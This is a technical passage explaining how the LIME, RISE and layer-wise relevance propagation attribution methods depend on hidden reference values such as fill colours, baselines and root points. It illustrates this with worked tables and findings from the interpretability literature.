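For a linear model, the limit is simple at any kernel width. Let $\lambda_u$ be the model's weight for pixel $u$, $\xi_u$ the pixel's original value and $\bar\xi_u$ its fill value. Hiding superpixel $j$ changes each of its pixels from $\xi_u$ to $\bar\xi_u$, which lowers the output by the same amount whatever happens to the rest of the image. The output is thus already a linear function of the mask, and the regression recovers it:

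$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in j} \lambda_u\,(\xi_u - \bar\xi_u)$$

Each pixel contributes its weight times the difference between its value and the fill value. This is SHAP's formula for a linear model, with the fill value in place of the background mean.

The next table applies the formula to superpixels of four pixels each, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Pixel values | Model weights | Black fill | Grey fill (0.5) | Own mean (default) |
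|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | −2.0 | 0 |

In the second row the superpixel isn't uniform, but it still scores zero under the default fill, because the model weights all four pixels equally and their differences from the mean cancel. Every superpixel would also score zero for a model that measures an image's total brightness. The default fill preserves each superpixel's average colour, and LIME can only measure the effect of what the fill removes. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that superpixels cannot explain a model that recognises retro photographs by their sepia tone.

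The last row resembles an experiment by Garreau and Mardaoui with a handwritten digit and a linear model whose weights increase towards the lower right corner. With a black fill, a superpixel in that corner scored zero despite its large weights, because all its pixels were already black.

The results for text and tables are similar. For text, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) find an explicit limit in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. When the model is linear, a word's score is approximately its weight times its value in the document. This is again a distance from the fill value, because deleting a word sets its value to zero. For tables, Garreau and von Luxburg find that a linear model's scores are proportional to its weights, by a factor the bins determine, and that a column the model ignores scores zero apart from sampling noise.

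For nonlinear models, Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME with integrated gradients, using LIME's fill image as the baseline and adding up the pixel scores in each superpixel. They measured the overlap between the two methods' top five superpixels as the number in both lists divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer, 0.71 for a 12-layer network, and between 0.35 and 0.43 for three large image classifiers. Two random lists would overlap by about 0.05. LIME's fill image therefore seems to act much like the baseline in integrated gradients, though the match is weaker in large networks. They also note that the scores themselves differ considerably even where the lists agree.

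### Kernel width, segmentation and regularisation

The kernel width has no effect on a linear model, but it matters as soon as parts of the input interact. Take an image with three superpixels and a model that returns 1 if the first two are both visible and 0 otherwise. If LIME uses all eight masks equally often, the scores are:

| Kernel width | First superpixel | Second superpixel | Third superpixel |
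|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.25 (default) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Very narrow | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a very narrow kernel, only the original and the images with one superpixel hidden have any weight, and LIME gives the same scores as occlusion. A wide kernel also gives weight to images in which the other important superpixel is already hidden, so hiding the first makes no further difference. At the default width, the third superpixel gets a small score even though the model ignores it. The same remainder can also keep a uniform superpixel from scoring exactly zero.

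Users may not know which width their software uses. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_image* wraps the same image explainer but sets the default width to 25 instead of 0.25. If the distances stay between 0 and 1, as in the original code, every mask then has a weight above 0.999, and the explanation is no longer local. The original code also uses 25 for text, but it multiplies the distances by 100 first, so the weights are the same as for images with 0.25. The choice of width can determine whether a feature appears in the explanation. For tables, Garreau and von Luxburg's *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) shows that changing one parameter of the method can make an important feature disappear.

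LIME's default fill is each superpixel's mean colour, so changing the segmentation changes the fill. Finer superpixels usually have means closer to the original pixels. If each superpixel were a single pixel, the fill would be identical to the image and every score would be zero. A fixed fill colour doesn't depend on the segmentation, but the segmentation still affects how LIME divides the score among superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui used a black fill to study a model that returns 1 if all the pixels of some shape are bright. A superpixel that contains the whole shape scores 1, but if the shape extends into a second superpixel, both score about one half, even if the second contains only a sliver of the shape.

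Regularisation is a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero. The released code uses ridge regression, which adds the sum of the squared coefficients to the error. With 1,000 masks and about 60 superpixels, this shrinks the scores by roughly 1%, and changing the fill can alter them far more. Feature selection also has a larger effect on what the user reads. The text explainer reports ten words by default, and an omitted word may have scored only slightly lower than the tenth. For images, users typically look at the five superpixels with the highest positive scores.

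The documentation for InterpretML, another library that includes LIME, warns in *Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations* that LIME's explanations are sometimes unstable and depend heavily on how the method perturbs the input.

### Why the scores need not add up

For a linear model, LIME's image scores satisfy completeness in the limit. Adding the formula above over all superpixels gives the output for the original image minus the output for the fill image. Garreau and Mardaoui's shape detector shows that completeness can fail for other models. With a wide kernel and a shape that crosses $p$ superpixels, each of those superpixels scores $1/2^{p-1}$, so together they score $p/2^{p-1}$. This is less than 1 when $p > 2$, but completeness requires a sum of 1 because the model returns 1 for the original image and 0 for the black image.

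| Superpixels that the shape crosses | LIME score of each | Sum | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 5/16 | 1/5 |

Hiding a superpixel makes a difference only if all the others that contain the shape are visible, and with more superpixels, fewer masks meet that condition. The sum of the scores can also be too large. In the example with three superpixels, it is about 1.55 at the default width.

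The regression causes this, because completeness depends on the outputs with every part present and with every part absent, and a fitted line need not pass through either. The Shapley kernel gives both points infinite weight, which forces the line through them. LIME's kernel gives the original image a weight of 1, the same as any very similar image, and gives the fully painted image almost none. More masks don't help, since Garreau and von Luxburg prove for tabular data that the linear model's error generally stays above zero however many samples LIME draws.

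People still often read LIME's scores as changes in probability. In an example that comes with the software, a classifier gives a post a probability of 0.57 of being about atheism, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" score 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both words lowers the probability to about 0.31, a drop that matches the sum of their scores, 0.26. This reading is accurate when the model is nearly linear over the change, which the user can check by deleting the words and rerunning the model.

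## How RISE masks pixels

RISE hides random parts of an image, runs the model on each masked copy and scores each pixel by the model's average output over the copies where that pixel is visible. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) designed it for image models whose internals the user cannot see. They object that LIME's superpixels may not match the regions that affect the model's output, whereas RISE needs no segmentation. In one of their examples, a classifier finds a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlights the black sheep.

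### From a small grid to a heatmap

For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the standard procedure is:

1. Draw a grid of 7 × 7 cells and set each cell to 1 with probability $p$, usually 0.5, and otherwise to 0.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 × 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells into each other. Most pixels of the resulting mask have values between 0 and 1.
3. Cut a 224 × 224 window out of the enlarged grid at a random position, so that the cells fall in different places from one mask to the next.
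4. Multiply the image by the mask, pixel by pixel, and record the model's score for the class of interest.
5. Repeat this thousands of times, add up the masks, each multiplied by its score, and divide by $p$ times the number of masks.

A mask that keeps the important pixels gets a high score and so counts more in the sum. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for the classifier VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, running the model once per mask.

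### The average that the masks estimate

Suppose for now that masks contain only zeros and ones. Let $I$ be the image, $M$ a random mask and $\odot$ multiplication pixel by pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues define the score of pixel $\lambda$ as the expected output given that the mask keeps the pixel:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1]$$

A factor of $M(\lambda)$ can take the place of the condition, because it is 1 for masks that keep the pixel and 0 for the rest:

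$$S(\lambda) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)\,f(I \odot M)]}{p}$$

Dividing by $p$, the share of masks that keep the pixel, turns the result into an average over those masks alone. With $N$ sampled masks in place of all possible ones, the estimate is

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

and this is the calculation in step 5.

### The missing subtraction

RISE never subtracts the average output when the pixel is hidden. Call that average $S_0(\lambda)$, and let $\mu$ be the mean output over all masks. Since $\mu = p\,S(\lambda) + (1-p)\,S_0(\lambda)$, the RISE score is

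$$S(\lambda) = \mu + (1-p)\,[S(\lambda) - S_0(\lambda)]$$

The offset $\mu$ is the same for every pixel, and only the term in brackets varies. A pixel that has no effect on the model's output therefore scores $\mu$ rather than zero.

The Banzhaf value, a rule from the theory of voting power, does subtract. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, set the two side by side. Both give equal weight to every set of features that includes feature $i$, but the Banzhaf value also subtracts the output for each set without it:

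$$B_i = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}}\sum_{S \not\ni i}\big[u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\big]$$

The table compares them on an image with three patches, A, B and C, when a mask keeps each patch with probability one half.

| The model returns 1 when | Mean output | RISE: A and B, each | RISE: C | Banzhaf: A and B, each | Banzhaf: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are both visible | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
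| A or B is visible | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

None of these models uses patch C, but its RISE score ranges from 0.25 to 1. When either A or B is enough, C scores 0.75, which is more than A scores when the model requires A. The scores also violate completeness, because they sum to 1.25, 2.75 and 3, whereas the output changes by 1, 1 and 0 between the full image and the empty one. Because probabilities are never negative, a patch that counts against the class still gets a positive score, though one below $\mu$.

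None of this changes the order of the pixels. With $p = 0.5$, the RISE score is $\mu$ plus half the Banzhaf value, so the two rank patches identically. LIME's image scores also approach the Banzhaf value as its kernel widens. RISE and wide-kernel LIME would therefore produce the same ranking if they used the same patches and the same fill.

Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, ran into the offset when they looked for a threshold that separates important pixels from irrelevant ones. The RISE scores of one traffic sign ran from 0.016 to 0.023 and those of another from 0.375 to 0.550, so the least important pixel of one image outscored the most important pixel of the other. Their remedy replaces $M_i(\lambda)/p$ in the estimator with

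$$\frac{M_i(\lambda) - p}{p(1-p)}$$

This amounts to subtracting the mean output from every score and dividing by $1-p$. The ranking of pixels stays the same, but a score of zero now means that the average output is the same whether the pixel is kept or masked. In the paper's examples, backgrounds score close to zero, and a necktie in a picture labelled "suit" scores below zero.

XAITK's *RISEStack* applies the correction by default, but Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.rise* does not. The Facebook code also omits the division by $p$, which halves every score at the default setting. A pixel's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which program produced it.

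### Zero is often grey rather than black

The colour of a hidden pixel depends on whether the mask multiplies the image before or after normalisation. Petsiuk and colleagues describe their masks as dimming pixels to zero intensity, which gives black if the mask multiplies the original image. But image classifiers usually receive normalised images, from which preprocessing has subtracted the mean colour of the training data. If the mask multiplies the normalised image, a hidden pixel takes on that mean colour. For ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train most standard classifiers, the mean is a brownish grey of about (124, 116, 104) on a scale from 0 to 255.

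Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) write in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* that Petsiuk and colleagues apply the RISE mask after preprocessing. DIANNA's tutorial for ResNet-50 follows the same order. Hatakeyama and colleagues, however, describe masked pixels as black (0, 0, 0). Facebook's code multiplies whatever array it receives, so RISE with its default settings produces a grey fill if the user normalises the image beforehand and a black fill if the model normalises it internally.

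With a grey fill, a mask value of 0.5 moves a pixel halfway to the mean colour. This makes a black pixel brighter, so the term "dimming" is inaccurate. On a brain scan, a grey fill adds pale blotches to the dark background.

Multiplying pixel values by a mask is even stranger when the values are codes rather than brightnesses. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) applies RISE to maps of semiconductor wafers, in which each point is background, a chip that passed its test or a chip that failed. If a model receives these as 0, 1 and 2, a mask value of 0.5 changes the code for a failed chip into the code for one that passed.

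The fill can change which parts of an image RISE highlights. Brunke and colleagues tried black, grey, white, the mean colour and a heavily blurred copy of the image, with 16,384 masks per map. For one photograph of a bird, RISE highlighted the left wing with one fill and the feet with another. They show four such photographs but don't report how common these cases are.

Hatakeyama and colleagues made the fill colour part of the explanation by masking images in red, green, blue, white and black and computing a separate map for each colour. One model had mistaken a "priority road" sign for a "no vehicles" sign. Covering the centre of the sign lowered the "no vehicles" score with every colour except white, so a user who masked only in white would have missed that the centre mattered. For ImageNet photographs, many of the maps depended little on the fill colour. The researchers take this to mean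 that the classifier relied more on texture in those cases.

### Why the masks are soft

The simplest design would keep or remove each pixel independently. Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons against it. First, slight changes to pixel values can greatly alter a classifier's output, so the scattered holes might themselves distort it. Second, an image of 224 × 224 pixels has $2^{50176}$ such masks, compared with $2^{49}$ for a grid of 7 × 7 cells, so a few thousand samples would give a much poorer estimate. Independent masks would also almost never hide an object, since about half of its pixels would remain visible each time.

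Interpolation avoids sharp edges in the masked image and makes the heatmap smooth, but it also means that a pixel can be partly missing, for example when it is multiplied by 0.3. The definition of $S(\lambda)$ covers only masks whose value at pixel $\lambda$ is 1, and few pixels have that value after interpolation. The estimator instead includes every mask, weighted by its value at $\lambda$.

A simple example shows that these are different quantities. Suppose a model returns the value of one pixel, which is 1 in the original image and 0 when hidden. By the definition, that pixel should score 1. With soft masks and $p = 0.5$, its score approaches about 0.72 as the number of masks grows. A pixel one cell to the side scores about 0.56, although the model ignores it, and only pixels at least two cells away get the offset of 0.50. Hatakeyama and colleagues' correction removes the offset but not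 the extra score that neighbouring pixels receive. Under the definition above, RISE's estimate of importance is unbiased only with hard masks, although *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for tissue images, describes it as unbiased.

### Grid size, keeping probability and the number of masks

Facebook's code and DEEL's Xplique library still default to a 7 × 7 grid and $p = 0.5$. Brunke and colleagues point out that the original paper doesn't explain the choice.

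The keeping probability $p$ matters most when an image contains several copies of the same object. Suppose a photograph shows four goldfish, each filling one cell, and the classifier outputs 1 for "goldfish" if at least one is visible and 0 otherwise. With $p = 0.5$, only one mask in 16 hides all four, so a cell with a fish scores 1 and an empty cell scores 0.94. With $p = 0.1$, the empty cell scores 0.34. For 8,000 hard masks, the sampling error of the empty cell's score is about 0.01 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.02 at $p = 0.1$, so the gap between the two scores grows from about 6 times the error to about 30 times. A low $p$ has the opposite effect on a model that needs three patches at once, because only one mask in a thousand shows all three at $p = 0.1$, compared with one in eight at $p = 0.5$.

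Brunke and colleagues observed the goldfish problem in a real photograph. At $p = 0.5$, three runs with 32,768 masks each gave visibly different maps, but at $p = 0.1$ the maps agreed. Of 1,000 random ImageNet images, only 389 reached agreement at $p = 0.5$. That count depends heavily on the threshold for agreement, which they set at the most common distance between maps in their sample, so many images were bound to miss it.

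*GeoXplain* (2026), which applies RISE to weather models, reports how quickly the noise falls as masks are added. The correlation between maps from independent sets of masks rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024. This is almost exactly the increase expected if the variance of the noise is inversely proportional to the number of masks. On that assumption, 8,000 masks would bring the correlation to about 0.94. The test covered only nine cases, and *GeoXplain* describes the results as preliminary.

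Meijer and Bos (2025), in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, found the same pattern in a related method, which uses RISE's masks to explain how close together a model places two items, such as a picture and a caption. Distance Explainer ranks the masked images by distance instead of weighting them by a score. The standard deviation per pixel between runs was 0.139 with 100 masks, 0.064 with 500 and 0.031 with 2,000, so halving the noise takes about four times as many masks.

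A finer grid shows more detail but adds noise. With 1,000 masks, Meijer and Bos judged grids of 2 × 2 and 4 × 4 too coarse and anything above 32 × 32 too noisy, while grids between 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 showed details such as a bee's wings. Using more masks reduced the noise in the finer grids. Brunke and colleagues found that increasing the grid from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 separated the individual dogs in a photograph.

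The keeping probability can change which parts of an image the map highlights, as well as how noisy the map is, so using more masks doesn't remove the need to choose it carefully. Meijer and Bos compared a photograph of a car with the caption "a bicycle". When the masks kept 10% of the image or less, the map highlighted the wheels, perhaps because wheels on their own could belong to a bicycle. When they kept 20% or more, it highlighted the body of the car. Meijer and Bos advise users to try a range of values. DIANNA's *Source code for rise_image* includes a routine that automatically tests values from 0.1 to 0.9 and chooses the one at which the model's outputs vary most. This helps with the goldfish, but it can give two images different keeping probabilities, and their scores different offsets.

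## How layer-wise relevance propagation uses zero as its reference

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, passes the output score back through the network without altering the input. Its rules for dividing the score still imply a comparison with a reference value, which is zero under the simplest rule.

### Dividing the output layer by layer

LRP first runs the network forwards and records each unit's activation. It then works backwards and assigns each unit a relevance $R$. In the output layer, the unit for the class of interest gets a relevance equal to its own score, and all other units get zero. Suppose unit $i$ has activation $x_i$ and feeds unit $j$ in the next layer through the weight $w_{ij}$. Its contribution to unit $j$ is $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$, and the basic rule, LRP-0, divides the relevance of $j$ in proportion to these contributions:

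$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Under the conservation rule, the shares of each unit's relevance add up to the whole, so the total is the same in every layer and the pixel scores sum to the output. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) points out that this is a weak requirement. A method could divide the score equally among all pixels, or give all of it to the first one, and still satisfy the rule.

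The basic rule can produce very large scores that cancel. If two inputs' contributions of 100 and −99 sum to 1, the inputs get 100 and −99 times the unit's relevance. Three variants reduce this problem.

The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\sum_{i'} z_{i'j})}\,R_j$$

The gamma rule strengthens positive weights. With $w^+$ for the positive part of a weight,

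$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\,R_j$$

The alpha-beta rule divides relevance among positive and negative contributions separately, with $\alpha + \beta = 1$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} + \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-}\right) R_j$$

For example, a unit might have inputs 3, 1 and 1, weights 2, 2 and −3, and no bias, which is the constant that many units add to their weighted sum. The inputs contribute 6, 2 and −3, so the unit outputs 5. If its relevance is also 5, the rules divide that relevance among the inputs as follows.

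| Rule | First input | Second input | Third input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | 2 | −3 | 5 |
| Epsilon, $\epsilon = 1$ | 5 | 1.67 | −2.5 | 4.17 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 4.62 | 1.54 | −1.15 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ | 7.5 | 2.5 | −5 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 3.75 | 1.25 | 0 | 5 |

The epsilon rule loses some relevance between the output and the inputs. The example uses an epsilon of 1, which is far larger than usual, to make the loss visible. As gamma grows, the gamma rule's results approach those in the last row, where inputs that lower the unit's output get no relevance.

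### Why the basic rule equals gradient times input

Most image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, the basic rule gives each pixel a relevance score equal to its gradient multiplied by its value. Ancona and colleagues prove this for the epsilon rule with a negligible epsilon and credit earlier proofs to Shrikumar et al. (2016) and Kindermans et al. (2016).

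The proof starts at the output and works down layer by layer. Suppose the relevance of unit $j$ is $R_j = c_j x_j$, where $c_j$ is the gradient of the output with respect to $x_j$. This is true of the output unit, whose gradient with respect to itself is 1. An active ReLU outputs its total input, so if the denominator of the rule is that total input, it cancels $x_j$. Unit $i$ then receives $x_i w_{ij} c_j$ from unit $j$. Inactive units have zero relevance, so the relevance of unit $i$ is the sum of these amounts over all active units $j$. This sum equals $x_i$ times the gradient of the output with respect to $x_i$, so relevance has the same form one layer down.

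Gradient times input measures how much the output would fall if the feature dropped to zero and the gradient stayed constant. It extrapolates linearly to an all-zero input without running the network on it. Unless the network is linear over that distance, its actual output for the all-zero input can be quite different from the extrapolated value.

The cancellation works only if the denominator includes the unit's bias. The version of the epsilon rule in Ancona and colleagues' proof includes it, so the bias gets a share of the relevance like any other contribution. That share never reaches the pixels, so the pixel scores don't sum to the output. Other versions leave the bias out of the denominator and divide all the relevance among the inputs, which conserves relevance but breaks the equality with gradient times input.

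The table shows both versions for a ReLU with a single input $x = 3$, a weight of 1 and three different biases. The last column gives the score from DeepLIFT, the method behind DeepSHAP, with an all-zero input as the baseline.

| Unit | Output at 3 | Output at 0 | LRP, bias gets a share | LRP, bias gets nothing | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(0, x - 1)$ | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| $\max(0, x)$ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
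| $\max(0, x + 1)$ | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Only DeepLIFT's score equals the change in output in every row. All three scores agree when there is no bias. This matches another result from Ancona and colleagues, who prove that LRP with the epsilon rule is equivalent to DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and every nonlinearity outputs zero for an input of zero.

LRP compares every unit with a state in which its total input and its output are both zero. "Zero signal" is a more accurate name for this reference than "black image", because an all-zero image still activates some hidden units when a network has biases, and there may be no image that puts the whole network in the zero state. By contrast, DeepLIFT runs the network on the all-zero image and uses the resulting activations as its reference.

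In practice, it matters whether the nonlinearity outputs zero when its input is zero, as the hyperbolic tangent does and the sigmoid does not. At each unit, LRP in effect replaces the gradient with the ratio of the unit's output to its total input. When the total input is 0.01, this ratio is close to 1 for the hyperbolic tangent. A sigmoid outputs about 0.5 for the same input, so the ratio is about 50, although the gradient is only 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions for networks with sigmoid units, because the scores concentrated on a few features.

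### Regression outputs and multiplied signals

Conservation also fixes a reference for the output. Montavon and colleagues treat an output of zero as the absence of the object, which makes sense for a classifier that detects cats but less sense for a model that predicts house prices. If the model predicts $300,000 in a district where the average is $280,000, a buyer probably wants to know where the extra $20,000 comes from, but LRP divides up the whole $300,000.

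Subtracting 280,000 from the output does not solve this, because it only changes the bias of the last layer. If biases get their own share of the relevance, every input keeps its score; otherwise, every score shrinks by a factor of 15 and the ranking stays the same. Explaining the difference from an average house also requires changing what the hidden units are compared with. Letzgus and colleagues (2022) adapt these methods to regression by making the reference value explicit.

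Multiplying two signals in a network creates a different problem. Suppose a unit outputs $ab$, with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$. Gradient times input assigns 6 to $a$ and 6 to $b$, which add up to twice the output. Dividing the output equally, 3 to each, restores conservation and matches the Shapley values for a baseline of zero. Arras et al. (2017) adjusted LRP for recurrent networks, which contain such products. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, multiply signals in every attention layer, and AttnLRP (2024) extends LRP to them.

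### A reference point for every neuron

So far the rules look like recipes, and Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that the choice among them had been mainly heuristic. They set out to justify it with deep Taylor decomposition. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by its value there plus its gradient times the distance from it. If the function is zero at the chosen point $\tilde x$, called the root point, the first-order terms can serve as attributions:

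$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde x}\,(x_i - \tilde x_i)$$

The root point is a baseline with two extra requirements. The model's output there must be zero, and the root point should be as close as possible to the actual input. In an example from Montavon and colleagues, the input is a photograph of a building, and a good root point is the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky unchanged.

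Finding such an image for a whole network is slow and sometimes impossible, so they look for a root point for one unit at a time, which is much easier. A ReLU with a positive total input reaches zero where that total input is zero. For three inputs, these root points form a plane, and choosing different points on it leads to different LRP rules. In the earlier example, the unit's total input is $2x_1 + 2x_2 - 3x_3$, and each rule's scores imply the following root point.

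| Rule | Root point | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | (0, 0, 0) | 6, 2, −3 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | (0.69, 0.23, 0.62) | 4.62, 1.54, −1.15 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ | (−0.75, −0.25, −0.67) | 7.5, 2.5, −5 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | (1.13, 0.38, 1) | 3.75, 1.25, 0 |
| $w^2$ | (2.41, 0.41, 1.88) | 1.18, 1.18, 2.65 |
| $z^B$, inputs from 0 to 4 | (2.12, 0.71, 1.88) | 1.76, 0.59, 2.65 |

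The last two rules come from Montavon and colleagues. The $w^2$ rule picks the root nearest to the actual input and divides relevance by the squares of the weights. The $z^B$ rule is for inputs with a known lowest value $l_i$ and highest value $h_i$, such as pixels. It moves from the actual input towards the allowed point that lowers the unit's total input most, and stops where the total input reaches zero. Each input's share of $R_j$ is then proportional to

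$$(x_i - l_i)\,w_{ij}^+ + (x_i - h_i)\,w_{ij}^-$$

where $w^-$ is the negative part of a weight.

The third input's score depends heavily on the root point. Its weight is negative, so the basic rule, which compares its value of 1 with 0, gives it −3. The $z^B$ rule compares it with 1.88 and gives it the highest score of the three inputs, because lowering this input raises the output.

This account gives a reason to prefer $\alpha = 1$ to $\alpha = 2$ in hidden layers that follow ReLUs. These layers have no negative activations, so the root for $\alpha = 1$ is a possible state but the root for $\alpha = 2$ is not. Montavon and colleagues recommend the $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ rule, which they call $z^+$, for such layers and the $z^B$ rule for pixels. They tested these ideas on a network with one hidden layer, trained to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit. A Taylor expansion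 of the whole network lost much of the relevance. The $w^2$ rule conserved it, but the maps were blurred and did not line up well with the digits. The maps from the $z^B$ rule were also blurred but lined up well.

In this account, the reference is local to each hidden unit. The network in that experiment had 400 hidden units, and each active one had its own root point in pixel space, so there is no single image that the input was compared with.

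Montavon and colleagues also want all scores to be positive because they assume the image contains no evidence against the class. Ancona and colleagues dispute this. When they removed the pixels with negative scores from a handwritten digit, the output for its class rose, so those pixels had been evidence against that class.

### What happens when the zero moves

As with RISE, the colour that zero stands for depends on how the pixels are encoded. In Montavon and colleagues' digit experiment, black was −0.5 and white was 1.5, so zero was a dark grey. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) introduced a test of whether this convention affects explanations.

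They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixels from 0 to 1, then built a second network for the same digits with pixels from −1 to 0. To do this, they added a constant vector $m$ to every input and corrected the biases of the first layer:

$$b_2 = b_1 - w^\top m$$

The correction cancels the shift exactly, so the two networks, which share the same weights, also have the same hidden activations and output for every digit. Both classify 98.3% of digits correctly. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should therefore explain them identically, a property they call input invariance.

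Gradients pass the test because they depend only on the weights and on which units are active. LRP with the basic rule and gradient times input both fail because they always give a score of zero to a pixel whose value is 0. Such pixels are part of the black background in the first network and part of the white digit in the second. Integrated gradients fails with an all-zero baseline but passes with a black one, because the black baseline is the lowest pixel value in the data and so shifts with it.

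Kindermans and colleagues then chose the shift $m$ so that the gradient times the shifted input would resemble a drawing of a cat, and limited it to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The heatmaps from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with either baseline all showed the cat. Only PatternAttribution was unaffected. That method is a form of deep Taylor decomposition that estimates its root points from how the inputs vary together with each unit's output in the data, and adding a constant doesn't change that relationship.

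The two LRP maps don't contradict each other, because an all-zero input is a black image for the first network and a white image for the second. The maps therefore use different references, as they would if someone had chosen two different baselines. But in LRP nobody explicitly chooses the reference. The preprocessing code determines which image counts as zero, and the person reading the heatmap may not know what that code does.

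Deep Taylor decomposition offers a better defence, because the test covers only the basic rule and PatternAttribution. Under the $z^B$ rule, a pixel's share depends on its distances from the limits $l_i$ and $h_i$. If the limits shift with the pixels, the distances and scores stay the same. The $w^2$ rule uses the pixel values only through the relevance that arrives from the layer above. Either rule would therefore pass the test if used in the first layer, provided the user updates the $z^B$ limits for each pixel. Normalising the data also helps if it undoes the shift, though Kindermans and colleagues warn that this does not cover every transformation.

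### Do the root points justify the rules?

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that deep Taylor decomposition can't support LRP's rules in networks with several layers. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so a first-order expansion is exact only if the root point and the input lie on the same linear piece. If they lie on different pieces, the gradient can be entirely different at each point, and the error can be arbitrarily large.

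Montavon and colleagues keep all biases at or below zero so that the origin is always a root, a point where the output is 0. The unit $\max(0, x - 1)$ from the earlier table meets this condition, but its gradient at the origin is also 0. So for $x = 3$, expanding around the origin gives the input a score of 0, although the output is 2. Expanding around $x = 1$, the left edge of the sloped piece, gives a score of 2, which matches the output.

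With one hidden layer, a root at the edge is easy to find. In a deeper network, the relevance of a hidden unit also depends on all the layers above it. To avoid computing that dependence, the standard derivation assumes that each unit's relevance is its activation times a positive constant. Sixt and Landgraf object that the constant can hold only within one linear piece, and that the rules don't ensure the root points stay inside it. They tested this on a randomly initialised network with three layers of ten units, using 1,000 random inputs. For every rule they tried, some root points fell on a different piece, and some root points produced exactly the same output as the original input. This is enough to refute a general claim, but because the network was untrained, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in the networks people use.

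Their other objection would remain even if every root point were valid. It concerns how root points change when the input changes slightly. Deep Taylor decomposition expands the relevance of one layer, which already contains a root point $\tilde a(a)$, as a function of the layer below. For a single unit with weight $w$, the relevance is $w(a - \tilde a(a))$, and its derivative is

$$w\,(1 - \tilde a'(a))$$

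If the root point stays fixed for small changes in the input, the last term is zero, and Sixt and Landgraf prove that the whole procedure then reduces to the network's ordinary gradient times $(x - \tilde x)$. If the root point moves with the input, its rate of change enters the explanation, and the theory places no limit on that rate. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory is clearly insufficient, because a suitable choice of root point could produce any heatmap.

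In practice, people choose among a handful of rules rather than picking arbitrary root points, so the objection doesn't make every LRP heatmap arbitrary. But the user still needs some other reason for choosing a rule. Montavon et al. (2019), whom Sixt and Landgraf quote, largely accept this. They recommend different rules for different layers, and advise practitioners to inspect the network and ask the person concerned which kind of explanation is easiest to understand.

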